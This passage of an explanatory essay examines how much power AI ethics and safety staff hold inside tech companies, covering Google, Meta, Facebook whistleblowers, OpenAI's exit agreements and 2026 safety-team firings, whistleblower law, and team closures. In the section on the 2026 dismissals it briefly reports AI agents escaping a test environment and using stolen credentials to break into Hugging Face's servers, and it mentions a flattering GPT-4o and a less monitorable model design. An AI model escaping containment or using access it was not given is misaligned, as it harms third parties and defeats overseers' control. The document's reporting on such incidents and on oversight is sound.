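Much of what worked depended on timing and convenience. One team made a fairness change while its company was already moving a product to new hardware. Another practitioner persuaded product teams to accept a "time-box", a delay of a fixed number of weeks during which they had to show that they were working on the problem. Product managers found this easier to accept because they knew when it would end. However, a team can pass by showing effort, which doesn't protect users if the attempt fails. A third practitioner said of the work, "We try not to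 be a gate. We try to be a steering wheel." This person offered to cut paperwork for teams that took ethical concerns seriously.

Customers can help ethics staff. Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which companies put more effort into explaining their models after customers asked for explanations. Some of Wang and colleagues' interviewees also presented responsibility as a way to stand out from larger rivals. A small company can afford this more easily than a race to build bigger models.

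Support from senior leaders matters most when a team wants to introduce a new procedure. At one company, staff began with an optional review and spent their time "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to attend. Leaders later made the review compulsory. Facebook's Fairness Flow was still optional in 2021. At a few companies, senior leaders read the documents closely enough to notice when a product team might have picked only its best results. A minority of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked under stronger rules, which required an impact assessment at the start of development and a committee's approval for sensitive uses.

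These successes show that advice can have real influence, but much of that influence depends on particular people. One chief executive took an interest after attending an academic conference on fairness. Reorganisations can quickly undo these gains. James had three bosses during a three-month internship, and with each change the team lost people who knew what it had already tried. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff depended on these personal relationships.

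Employees who delay a launch by raising a problem may also harm their own careers, because companies usually promote people for launches and better metrics. Dave, who had started the ethics work at his company, left because he expected to discover a serious fault just before or after a launch and to have no protection if he reported it. Several interviewees thought this pressure was worse for women and people of colour, who were often the most committed to the work. Only some of the 25 interviewees raised this concern, and the study did not compare careers.

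Publicity can discourage responsible AI work as well as encourage it. Wang and colleagues heard from one person whose company did some of this work but was afraid to mention it or launch anything visible, in case journalists found fault with it.

### Whether advisers gain power over time

Privacy and security staff once had similar difficulties, but many companies now require products to pass both reviews before launch. Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees saw this as an example to follow. If AI ethics develops the same way, the advisory role of ethics staff may be an early stage.

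Researchers disagree about how much power the privacy profession gained. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, whose work Rakova and colleagues summarise, found that broad and ambiguous privacy laws could strengthen a company's privacy experts. Executives had to rely on the experts' judgement because they had no exact rules to follow. Waldman thinks the ambiguity mainly helped companies by letting them decide what the law meant. In his account, privacy staff are so tightly constrained that they end up serving the business of collecting data.

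Both accounts could be right, because Bamberger and Mulligan's evidence is about chief privacy officers' standing within the company, while Waldman's criticism is mostly about their influence over how much data it collects. An officer may gain a budget, a regular place on the board's agenda and control over a review process while the company goes on collecting almost as much data as before.

Regulators' choice of what to check may determine whether a company's review procedure works or only exists on paper. Asking to see the procedure gives the company a reason to have one, while penalizing each harmful result gives it a reason to make the procedure work. Taiwan's fines for unverified scam ads penalized results, since documentation alone would not have reduced the number of ads. Security also had an advantage that AI ethics often lacks, because a break-in usually harms the company itself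 and is hard to deny afterwards, while an unfair model may harm people who never find out.

Symbolic commitments to ethics can still help the staff who work on it. An interviewee told Wang and colleagues that "performative-ness" can make room for real action. A staff member at another organisation said that after it won a public award for ethics, the organisation felt it had to live up to it. Another practitioner waited for the chief executive to praise "rigor and quality" and then presented responsible AI as a way to achieve them. Staff can quote even an empty promise, but this helps them only if somebody in the company would be embarrassed to break it.

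Participants in a workshop run by Rakova and colleagues recommended that people at several levels of a company be able to veto a project.

### Telling decoupling from specialisation

Most of this evidence comes from small groups of volunteers, many of whom the researchers found through personal contacts. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined mentioned non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. Frustrated people may have been more willing to talk, or more afraid to, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Wang and colleagues partly balance the negative accounts by asking about successes, but two of the three researchers worked for a company in the responsible AI business.

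These studies include few product managers. Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees often said they knew little about how product teams made final decisions. The interviews are therefore good evidence that ethics staff lack authority, but weaker evidence about why a particular recommendation failed.

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) draws on about 22 hours of observing meetings and conversations at one organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI (RAI) processes. The title is a typical objection from developers who saw no need for the processes. Because the study covers only one organisation, it cannot show how common that attitude is elsewhere.

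Measures of outcomes are even rarer. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that clients or employers did not implement. This figure means little, because almost any adviser will have been ignored at least once.

A company could also say that it has divided the work sensibly. Ethics staff specialise in finding harm, and product managers specialise in weighing that harm against cost, speed and usefulness. Company lawyers and accountants advise in much the same way, and nobody calls their roles symbolic. To test this explanation, researchers would need to know what happens to the advice. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often a company approves a launch even though the product exceeds the limit on a bias metric.

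Even that count would not be enough, as the invented figures below show. Two companies each accept 75 of 100 recommendations. In the first, managers weigh the seriousness of the harm against the cost of the fix. In the second, they accept almost every cheap fix and refuse almost every expensive one.

| Recommendation | Number made | Accepted by the first company | Accepted by the second company |
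|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm, cheap fix | 40 | 38 | 38 |
| Serious harm, costly fix | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Minor harm, cheap fix | 40 | 28 | 35 |
| Minor harm, costly fix | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 75 |

Only the second row clearly separates the two companies. In the first, advice about serious harm can change a decision even when the change is expensive, as one would expect if managers respect their specialists. In the second, ethics work has no effect on decisions that would cost the company much. Researchers would have to exclude fixes required by law, since managers might accept those because of the lawyers.

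They would also need the ethics team's first assessment, written before any negotiation with the product team. Staff who expect a refusal often ask for less, and if they had stopped asking for costly changes, the company could report that it accepted nearly every recommendation.

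## Who controls internal research, and what speaking out costs

Staff who cannot stop a launch can still produce evidence, which has more influence when people outside the company can read it. In August 2020, five Meta teams recommended private accounts for teenagers, but executives sided with the growth team's forecast. Parents and regulators did not know about the disagreement, so executives could reject the recommendation without explaining why.

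Managers also decide which questions a research team may study, who reads the answers, and whether its members may warn anyone outside the company. If managers control all three, the team has influence only while they allow it. Some control is legitimate, because research can expose users' private data or help competitors, and a badly designed study can mislead the public. But a study that finds harm may help a plaintiff prove that the company knew about it, which gives the company a reason not to commission the study.

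### Google's Ethical AI team and the language-model paper

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which could publish criticism of technology that Google itself was using. In 2020 they wrote a paper on large language models with the linguist Emily Bender and others. These models learn to predict text from huge collections of it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned about the energy used in training, collections too big for anyone to check for racist and sexist material, and readers who take fluent text as a sign of understanding. In October 2020, Google had announced that it was using one such model, BERT, for almost every search in English.

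In November managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper, and offered to agree on a date to leave if it refused. She also complained to an internal mailing list about the paper's treatment and the company's record on diversity. On 2 December Google ended her employment immediately, and a manager cited her message to the mailing list. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, called this a resignation, but Gebru says Google fired her. She had offered to leave, but Google chose the date and cut off her access without discussing it with her.

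Dean said reviewers had been given one day's notice instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored newer research on efficiency and on reducing bias. Members of Gebru's team answered that reviewers often approved papers within a day. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review.

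The scientific objection had some merit. The paper cited an outside estimate that one elaborate search for a better model design had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In April 2021 Dean and his co-authors calculated that this was 88 times too high. But Google had told Gebru to withdraw the paper months earlier, and authors can fix a weak citation without withdrawing a paper. The paper passed peer review and came out in March 2021. Mitchell signed it "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and according to the acknowledgements, some of the seven authors had to remove their names because their employer required it.

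No public document shows that Google acted to protect its search business. The message to the mailing list could also explain the dismissal, though not the earlier demand to withdraw the paper. A different paper offers better evidence of commercial control, because its draft and published version can be compared and the case doesn't involve a dispute over anyone's conduct. In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for sensitive topics that year, in which researchers consulted the legal, policy and public relations teams. A senior manager told researchers who had written a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone". A draft had raised concerns that such systems could promote disinformation and political polarisation, but the published version said they could promote accurate information and diversity of content.

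Mitchell then used software to search her own company messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. It said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company, an allegation most employers would treat as serious. The same day, Dean told staff that Google had finished an inquiry into Gebru's departure and would change its procedures for publishing research. Google did not release the inquiry's findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether they supported Dean's account of the review.

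### Meta's research on children and on people who quit

Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, who studied how people used Meta's virtual-reality products, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company's lawyers had restricted research on harm to children. The Washington Post described documents that they and other current and former staff had given to Congress. According to those documents, after Frances Haugen's leak in 2021, Meta advised researchers working on sensitive subjects to involve lawyers, so that attorney–client privilege might keep their communications out of court. It also suggested avoiding words such as "illegal".

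The most specific allegation is about an interview in Germany, in which a teenager told researchers that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten, in virtual reality. Sattizahn said his manager ordered the recording and the written record deleted. Meta replied that privacy law requires a company to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. That could justify deleting the recording, but it is less clear why the company could not have kept an anonymous note of the report.

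Savage testified that children under 13 were common in Meta's virtual worlds and that the company avoided finding out how many there were. American privacy law puts extra duties on a company that knows a user is under 13, so a company can save money by not knowing. Meta called the allegations a false narrative built from a few examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022. If that figure is accurate, there was no general ban on such research. A list of the proposals Meta rejected or altered would better show whether lawyers kept researchers away from the most damaging questions.

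Court filings describe an earlier case in more detail. In 2020 Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of the effects of stopping Facebook use. According to the school districts' brief, people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. Meta ended the project and internally attributed the result to negative media coverage influencing the participants. One employee insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another compared keeping quiet about it to the conduct of tobacco companies. The districts add that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

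Stone, Meta's spokesman, said the company stopped because the method was flawed, since people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they left. This is a real difficulty because participants know they have quit, so no study of this kind can fully separate the effect of leaving from the effect of expecting to feel better.

Other experiments found similar but small effects. Before the 2020 American election, outside academics working with Meta paid thousands of users to leave Facebook for six weeks. An index of their happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. In this case Meta agreed to have the question studied without a veto over the results, which the academics released in 2025. The Mercury staff depended on their managers for publication, and the public learned of their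 result through a lawsuit.

### What three Facebook employees disclosed

Sophie Zhang, a data scientist, joined Facebook in 2018 to work on fake likes and comments. Most of these came from people who wanted to look popular, but she also found governments using them. Facebook allowed a person only one account but any number of Pages, which are meant for businesses and public figures. A political operator could give hundreds of Pages human names and use them to praise a president. Zhang found such Pages in Honduras and Azerbaijan, and investigated them largely in her spare time because political manipulation was outside her job.

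Facebook took nearly a year to act on the Honduran network and more than a year on the one in Azerbaijan. It fired Zhang for poor performance in September 2020. She refused a severance payment of about $64,000 that came with a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. On her last day she posted a long internal memo, which leaked. She later took documents to the Guardian and testified to a British parliamentary committee.

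Facebook's own announcements confirm the core of what Zhang found. In July 2019 it removed the Honduran network and linked it partly to people who ran the government's social media. The cause of the delay is more contested. Facebook disputed Zhang's account of its priorities and pointed to more than 100 manipulation networks it had removed. A company with a limited number of investigators has to decide which countries wait. Zhang's evidence shows which countries did, but she could not see every case competing for the investigators' time.

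Haugen, a product manager who worked on civic misinformation, copied tens of thousands of pages before she left in 2021. The pages included research on teenagers as well as the documents on ranking. One slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook objected that the figure applied only to girls who already had such problems, and that on 11 of the 12 subjects in the survey, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Both points are fair. The survey also could not establish Instagram's actual effects, because it asked girls what they thought those effects were. But Facebook did not dispute that its researchers had written the slide or that executives had seen the research.

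Her documents on cross-check, a programme that gave millions of prominent users extra protection from normal rule enforcement, led to clearer confirmation. Facebook had told its Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews its content decisions, that the programme affected a small number of decisions. After the leak, the Board concluded that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming.

Facebook also pointed out that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives, and had not worked on teenage safety. This is a reason to put less trust in her explanations of executives' decisions, but it has little bearing on documents that other people wrote.

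Arturo Béjar, an engineering director at Facebook until 2015, returned as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team from 2019 to 2021. That team ran the 2021 survey that asked young users about unwanted sexual advances. On 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified to the Senate, Béjar emailed the results to Zuckerberg and other executives and asked them to set goals for reducing such experiences. Mosseri, the head of Instagram, met with him, but Béjar testified in 2023 that Zuckerberg never answered.

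Meta replied that surveys of users' perceptions measure something different from its published figures, which estimate the share of all views that go to posts breaking its rules. The two can differ enormously without either being false. Suppose one view in 2,000 shows bullying, or 0.05 per cent, and a teenager sees 1,000 posts a week. If the bullying is spread evenly, the chance of seeing at least one such post is

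1 − 0.9995^1000 ≈ 39 per cent.

A company could publish the first number and appear almost free of bullying. That number also omits messages that upset a child without breaking a rule, which was one of Béjar's main complaints. He only had to prove that executives had a second number and did not publish it, even if the number Meta did publish was correct.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

At OpenAI, criticising the company after leaving could cost an employee much more than Zhang's severance. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention the agreement. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, thought he was giving up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

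Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision allowing it to do so and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel vested equity, though he may have signed them without reading closely. OpenAI removed nondisparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and released former staff from existing ones, unless the clauses were mutual.

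OpenAI never cancelled any equity, but that is weak evidence that the clause did no harm. If the threat of losing equity kept people quiet, OpenAI had no need to carry it out, and those people were the least likely to say at the time that they had been silenced.

Other terms may have restricted what staff could tell the government. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reports that whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's severance and non-disclosure agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that the agreements might be "stifling your employees from making protected disclosures to government regulators". Whistleblowers Blog's *Following whistleblower disclosure senators demand answers from OpenAI* reports that five other senators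 asked for information about the agreements. A company can often lawfully ask former staff not to disparage it, but SEC rules forbid agreements that impede the reporting of possible securities violations.

In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking AI companies to remove such clauses. The letter, covered in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), argued that the companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". It also asked them to give staff an anonymous way to reach a company's board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish those who went public after other channels had failed.

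### The dismissals of October 2026

Two years later a dispute began over what OpenAI's safety staff could tell independent experts as part of their jobs. At the start of October 2026 the company fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who was a programme manager on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In that incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July, its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

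OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics.

The three published their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking to The Information, a technology news site, for an article about a less monitorable model design. They argue that the article damaged their own work, which was to get companies to agree limits on such designs. Each also answered a more personal allegation:

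- Korbak said on social media that OpenAI had told him, without putting it in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. The letter describes the investigation as unprecedented, with internal policies "being developed in real time".
- Balesni had discussed limits on unmonitorable models with people outside the company. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.
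- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove the access, and it had not done so. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

Press reports point to a different channel, Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety research group Redwood Research. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in those chats (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal) reports that the company suspected a leak of model designs. An earlier Bloomberg report, cited in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), said that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The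 researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

Disappearing messages are consistent with either side's account. They protect a sensitive conversation if somebody steals a phone, and they also stop an employer from checking what an employee disclosed. The letter leaves open the possibility that the two sides disagreed about what counted as secret. Balesni could honestly believe he had removed everything sensitive while OpenAI believed the rest was still secret.

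Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, had left in July. He agreed that safety researchers should not be free to disclose any technical secret they like, but argued that OpenAI had to say what kind of information could justify such a damaging step. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, quotes his criticism. A design that a competitor could copy is very different from a finding that a new model is harder to monitor, although one document can contain both.

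Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Altman on 29 October and called the three "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, about poor monitoring of new models during testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If so, staff had raised the problem internally and executives had put the release schedule first. Constantin does not connect that warning to the three who were fired.

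OpenAI has not said what information it believed the researchers had mishandled, or which rule each had broken. The best evidence of motive would be whether other employees did similar things and kept their jobs, but that is not known either. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) notes that all three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks. Many colleagues had done the same. By the researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for "pacing", a term they credit to Wang. OpenAI did not fire everyone who publicly criticised the speed of development.

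The dismissals could discourage others even if they were justified. A researcher who does not know what the three did wrong cannot tell whether it is safe to call METR, so the cautious choice is not to call. This matters more because Altman had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep that promise and to write down how staff may work with outside groups. Clear rules would also help OpenAI show which one an employee had broken.

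Some people avoid the problem by resigning before they speak out. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about the race to build more powerful AI. New York's city council then invited him to testify, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). But researchers who resign lose access to the systems, and their knowledge soon goes out of date.

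### How much a whistleblower's evidence can prove

A leaker's choice of documents matters most when the question is how often something happened. Suppose a company's researchers produce 10,000 slides, and 100 of them overstate a harm. A leaker with access to all the slides could pick out those 100, enough for months of newspaper stories, even if the other 9,900 are reassuring.

Selection matters much less for establishing what the company knew on a particular date. A single genuine email can show that an executive received a warning, however many other emails exist. Records written before any dispute are especially useful, although the people who wrote them could still have exaggerated, for instance to win a bigger budget, or been wrong about the science.

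A former employee's grievance is a reason to check their claims against other evidence. Facebook had fired Zhang, but its own takedown notice supported her account of Honduras. Having made money at the company can also count against a critic. When David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and criticised it in The Atlantic that October, online commenters asked how much of its stock he had sold. If critics are dismissed as bitter when they were fired and as rich when they left voluntarily, almost no former employee will be believed. Documents help because readers can assess them without judging the character of the person who released them.

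The Google and OpenAI dismissals are harder to judge because neither company has published its investigation, although Gebru's emails and the researchers' letter are detailed. The companies may have to protect other employees' privacy and their own secrets, so their silence doesn't prove guilt or innocence. Outsiders can be more confident about the sequence of events than about the motive.

### What the law protects

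California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the largest models to punish certain employees for reporting a danger, even if the company has broken no law. The danger must be specific and substantial and come from a "catastrophic risk", broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The law also protects these employees when they report violations of SB 53 itself. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

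Many of the people in these cases would get no help from those provisions, even at a company that SB 53 covers. They protect only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which requires a reasonable belief that somebody has broken a law or regulation. Béjar would not have qualified under SB 53 because he was a consultant. Gebru's paper was about bias, energy and misleading text, which fall outside the law's definition because they do not kill 50 people in one incident. A chatbot that slightly worsened the depression of a million users would probably fall outside it too, because the harm would be spread across a million separate conversations.

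Legal protection also depends on who receives the report. SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company who have the power to act. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, wrote in comments quoted by Nolan that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside AI safety groups, and that there probably should not be one. Without some limit, an employee could give trade secrets to any group that called itself a safety organisation. But regulators often lack the expertise to assess a model, and companies themselves turn to METR for that reason.

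The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. It also protects some disclosures to the public, for example when an authority has failed to act in time or when danger is imminent. Whistleblowers must still have reasonable grounds to believe that a breach of the law has happened or is likely. The directive has no separate channel for private evaluators.

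In the United States, Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no threshold of 50 casualties. Companies could not make staff sign away these rights, and people fired for reporting could seek reinstatement and double back pay. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027. It would protect only reports to regulators, Congress and the employer, so a researcher in Korbak's position who was fired over messages to an outside evaluator would still need another legal argument.

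## Disbanding safety teams or moving them into product groups

A company can lose its internal critics without firing them if it closes their team and gives the members other jobs. Companies usually describe this as embedding, which means placing safety staff inside product or research groups instead of in a separate central team. Embedding can make products safer, but it can also end a dispute that a product group no longer wanted to have. The company's announcement tends to be the same in both cases.

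### What each arrangement gives up

A central team serves the whole company and reports to someone who doesn't run a product. It can hold every product to one standard and compare this year's launches with last year's. A product manager who dislikes its advice cannot cut its budget or block its members' promotions. But the manager can ignore the advice, and central staff often learn about a product late and see little of it, as some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees found.

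Safety staff embedded in product groups attend the planning meetings, read the code and can object while changes are still easy to make. However, the people whose work they check may also set their pay. If a product manager wants to launch in June and will write the safety specialist's performance review in July, the specialist has a personal reason to find few problems before the launch.

Embedding can also leave nobody responsible for adding up the risks. Suppose a company refuses to release any model with more than a 1 per cent chance of contributing to a disaster. It has one specialist for biological weapons, one for cyberattacks and one for loss of control over the model. Each puts the chance in their own field at 0.6 per cent and approves the release. If the three risks are independent, the overall chance is

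1 − 0.994³ ≈ 1.8 per cent,

which is almost twice the limit, although each specialist stayed within it. The true figure could be higher, because abilities combine. A model that is good at breaking into computers is more dangerous if it can also work for days without supervision.

Where specialists sit and whom they report to are separate choices. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has resident inspectors who work at nuclear power plants every day, but it employs them itself and moves them after some years so that they don't grow too close to the operator. An AI company could likewise seat its safety staff with product teams and let a central head of safety decide their pay. A company that announces only that staff are moving closer to its products hasn't explained whom they will report to.

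### The companies' case for embedding

Central reviewers often join a project too late to add more than filters and warnings. A specialist embedded in a product group can prevent a problem at the design stage. This work may not appear in any review, because the risky version is never built.

A small central team also cannot keep up with a large company. In mid-2022 Meta had about 83,500 employees and about two dozen people on its Responsible Innovation team, or roughly one for every 3,500 employees. At that ratio, most product teams would never meet a member of the Responsible Innovation team.

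A central team can make other employees less careful. Some product managers in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* did nothing about responsible AI because they assumed another team was handling it. If the company puts a specialist in the product group and makes the manager answerable for the result, the manager can no longer assume that responsibility lies with another team.

There is also a technical argument for including safety researchers in the group that trains an AI model. Much of what makes a model honest or cautious happens during training, so people outside that group can measure the result but have little chance to change it. For example, a safety researcher helping to choose the reward signals for the flattering version of GPT-4o might have questioned the one based on users' ratings before the model existed, whereas the testers at the end had only a feeling that something was off.

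Safety work is also specialised. Judging whether a model would help someone make a pathogen takes different training from judging its hacking ability, and the people who do this work may learn more from biologists and security engineers, respectively, than from each other.

Car manufacturing offers a successful precedent for moving safety staff into product groups. Toyota made quality the job of the workers on the assembly line instead of leaving it to inspectors at the end. But Toyota's workers can also pull a cord that stops the line if nobody solves a problem in time. Embedded safety staff at an AI company may have the same access to the work but no power to stop it.

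Most of these benefits come from early access, which a company can grant without letting product managers set the specialists' pay. The arguments are therefore good reasons to move safety staff into product groups, but weaker reasons to abolish their central team.

### Five closures at Meta, Twitter and Microsoft

Five well-known teams closed between December 2020 and November 2023. Only some of the closures were embedding in any meaningful sense.

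| Team | Closed | Size | Stated reason or context | What became of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Civic Integrity | December 2020 | Hundreds, in press accounts | To apply its election methods more widely | Staff joined a larger integrity organisation |
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | September 2022 | About two dozen | Company-wide cost-cutting | Most staff moved to other jobs, with no guarantee for the rest |
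| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | November 2022 | A small research team | Mass layoffs after Elon Musk's takeover | Almost everyone lost their job |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | March 2023 | Seven, down from about 30 in 2020 | To put more of the work inside product teams | A separate policy office remained |
| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | Not disclosed | To bring staff closer to core products | Most moved to generative AI, others to AI infrastructure |

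Facebook's Civic Integrity team worked on election interference and political misinformation. The company broke it up a month after the 2020 presidential election and five weeks before the attack on the Capitol. Frances Haugen, who worked on the team, told *60 Minutes* that the company had decided it could get rid of the team because the election had been calm. Guy Rosen, who ran integrity work at Facebook, replied that the company had merged the team into a larger one, not disbanded it.

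Rosen's description is accurate but incomplete. The staff moved from one central group to another, but they lost a separate mandate for elections and a leader who argued for it. It's impossible to know whether the old team would have reacted faster in January. Facebook had also switched off some temporary election measures after the vote, which executives could have done with or without a Civic Integrity team.

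Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in 2022, as its finances worsened. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) reports that in July the company had announced its first fall in revenue since listing, and that its shares had lost more than half their value since January. Zuckerberg had said that teams were "going to shrink". Meta told the Wall Street Journal that it remained committed to the team's objectives. A year earlier, Margaret Stewart, the vice-president who founded the team in 2018, had published a post explaining why she was optimistic about it.

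Closing this team saved Meta very little. If each member cost $500,000 a year, the team cost about $12 million, or 0.01 per cent of the company's 2021 revenue. Meta may still have closed it to cut costs, since cost-cutting drives consist largely of small savings, but money alone cannot explain why Meta picked this team out of the hundreds it could have closed.

Twitter's team had an unusual record of publishing findings that embarrassed the company. In 2021 it reported that the home timeline amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of the seven countries it studied. But the team was closed when Musk dismissed about half of Twitter's roughly 7,500 employees in November 2022, saying the company was losing more than $4 million a day. If a company cuts half its workforce team by team, any one team has about an even chance of being cut. People working on growth lost their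 jobs too, so the closure is poor evidence that ethics ranked below growth.

The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording of an October 2022 meeting at which John Montgomery, a Microsoft corporate vice-president for AI, told the company's ethics team that most of its members would move elsewhere. He presented this as a way to put more of the effort into individual product teams. He also described very high pressure from the top to get OpenAI's newest models "into customers hands at a very high speed". When asked to reconsider, he said the pressures remained the same. Five months later, Microsoft laid off the team's remaining seven members.

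Yet when Microsoft closed Ethics and Society, it kept its central Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules. Former members of the closed team told Platformer that colleagues often couldn't see how those rules applied to their products, and that the team had existed to show them. The company said it had been adding responsible AI staff for years, and in May 2023 its president, Brad Smith, counted nearly 350 people working in the area, 129 of them full-time. The loss of seven people is small against that total, but the recording does show that the person making the decision was thinking about speed.

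Meta's Responsible AI team, whose mandate was fairness rather than misinformation, lasted until the company's rush into generative AI. Most of its members then moved to the group building generative AI products, though Meta said they would still support responsible AI work across the company. They were now much closer to the most important launches, and they worked for the organisation responsible for them.

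### Superalignment and its promised share of compute

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work more often than any of these companies. In July 2023 it founded the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, to find out within four years how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured so far, to be used over the four years. By late 2023 the team had about 20 members.

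The promise tied the amount to OpenAI's supply in July 2023, though a casual reader might have taken it to mean a fifth of everything the company had. If that supply was 100 units, the team was due 20 in total. OpenAI might have provided these at perhaps five a year, but it could also have given one unit in the first year and the rest much later. If its supply then grew to 500 units, the full 20 would be only 4 per cent of it.

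OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, within days of both leaders' resignations. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that month Fortune reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its computing allocation had never come close to the promised 20 per cent and that executives had repeatedly refused its requests for more. The sources were anonymous, but their account agrees with Leike's public statement.

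OpenAI said it was integrating the team's members more deeply into its research. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over alignment work and left for Anthropic three months later. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had much more to do.

In a harsher reading, published in Lawfare, the best explanation seemed to be that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Another possible explanation is that Sutskever, one of the team's leaders, had lost a power struggle. He voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and his position in the company hardly recovered after Altman returned. A loss like that may end a team, whatever executives think of its research.

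The refused requests for compute are better evidence of subordination than the team's dissolution, because the refusals began while the team still existed and concerned a resource that other researchers could have used to build products. Even so, every group at an AI company wants more compute than it gets. Superalignment was different because OpenAI had announced a specific amount for it in advance, so outsiders could later ask whether the company had kept its word.

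Kokotajlo, the researcher who gave up his equity to remain free to criticise OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left (Nolan, 2025). In the interview (Fortune, 2024), he said he suspected that many of them shared his belief that the company was fairly close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, and was not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on research about AGI's risks, with communications and lobbying staff gaining influence over what researchers could publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

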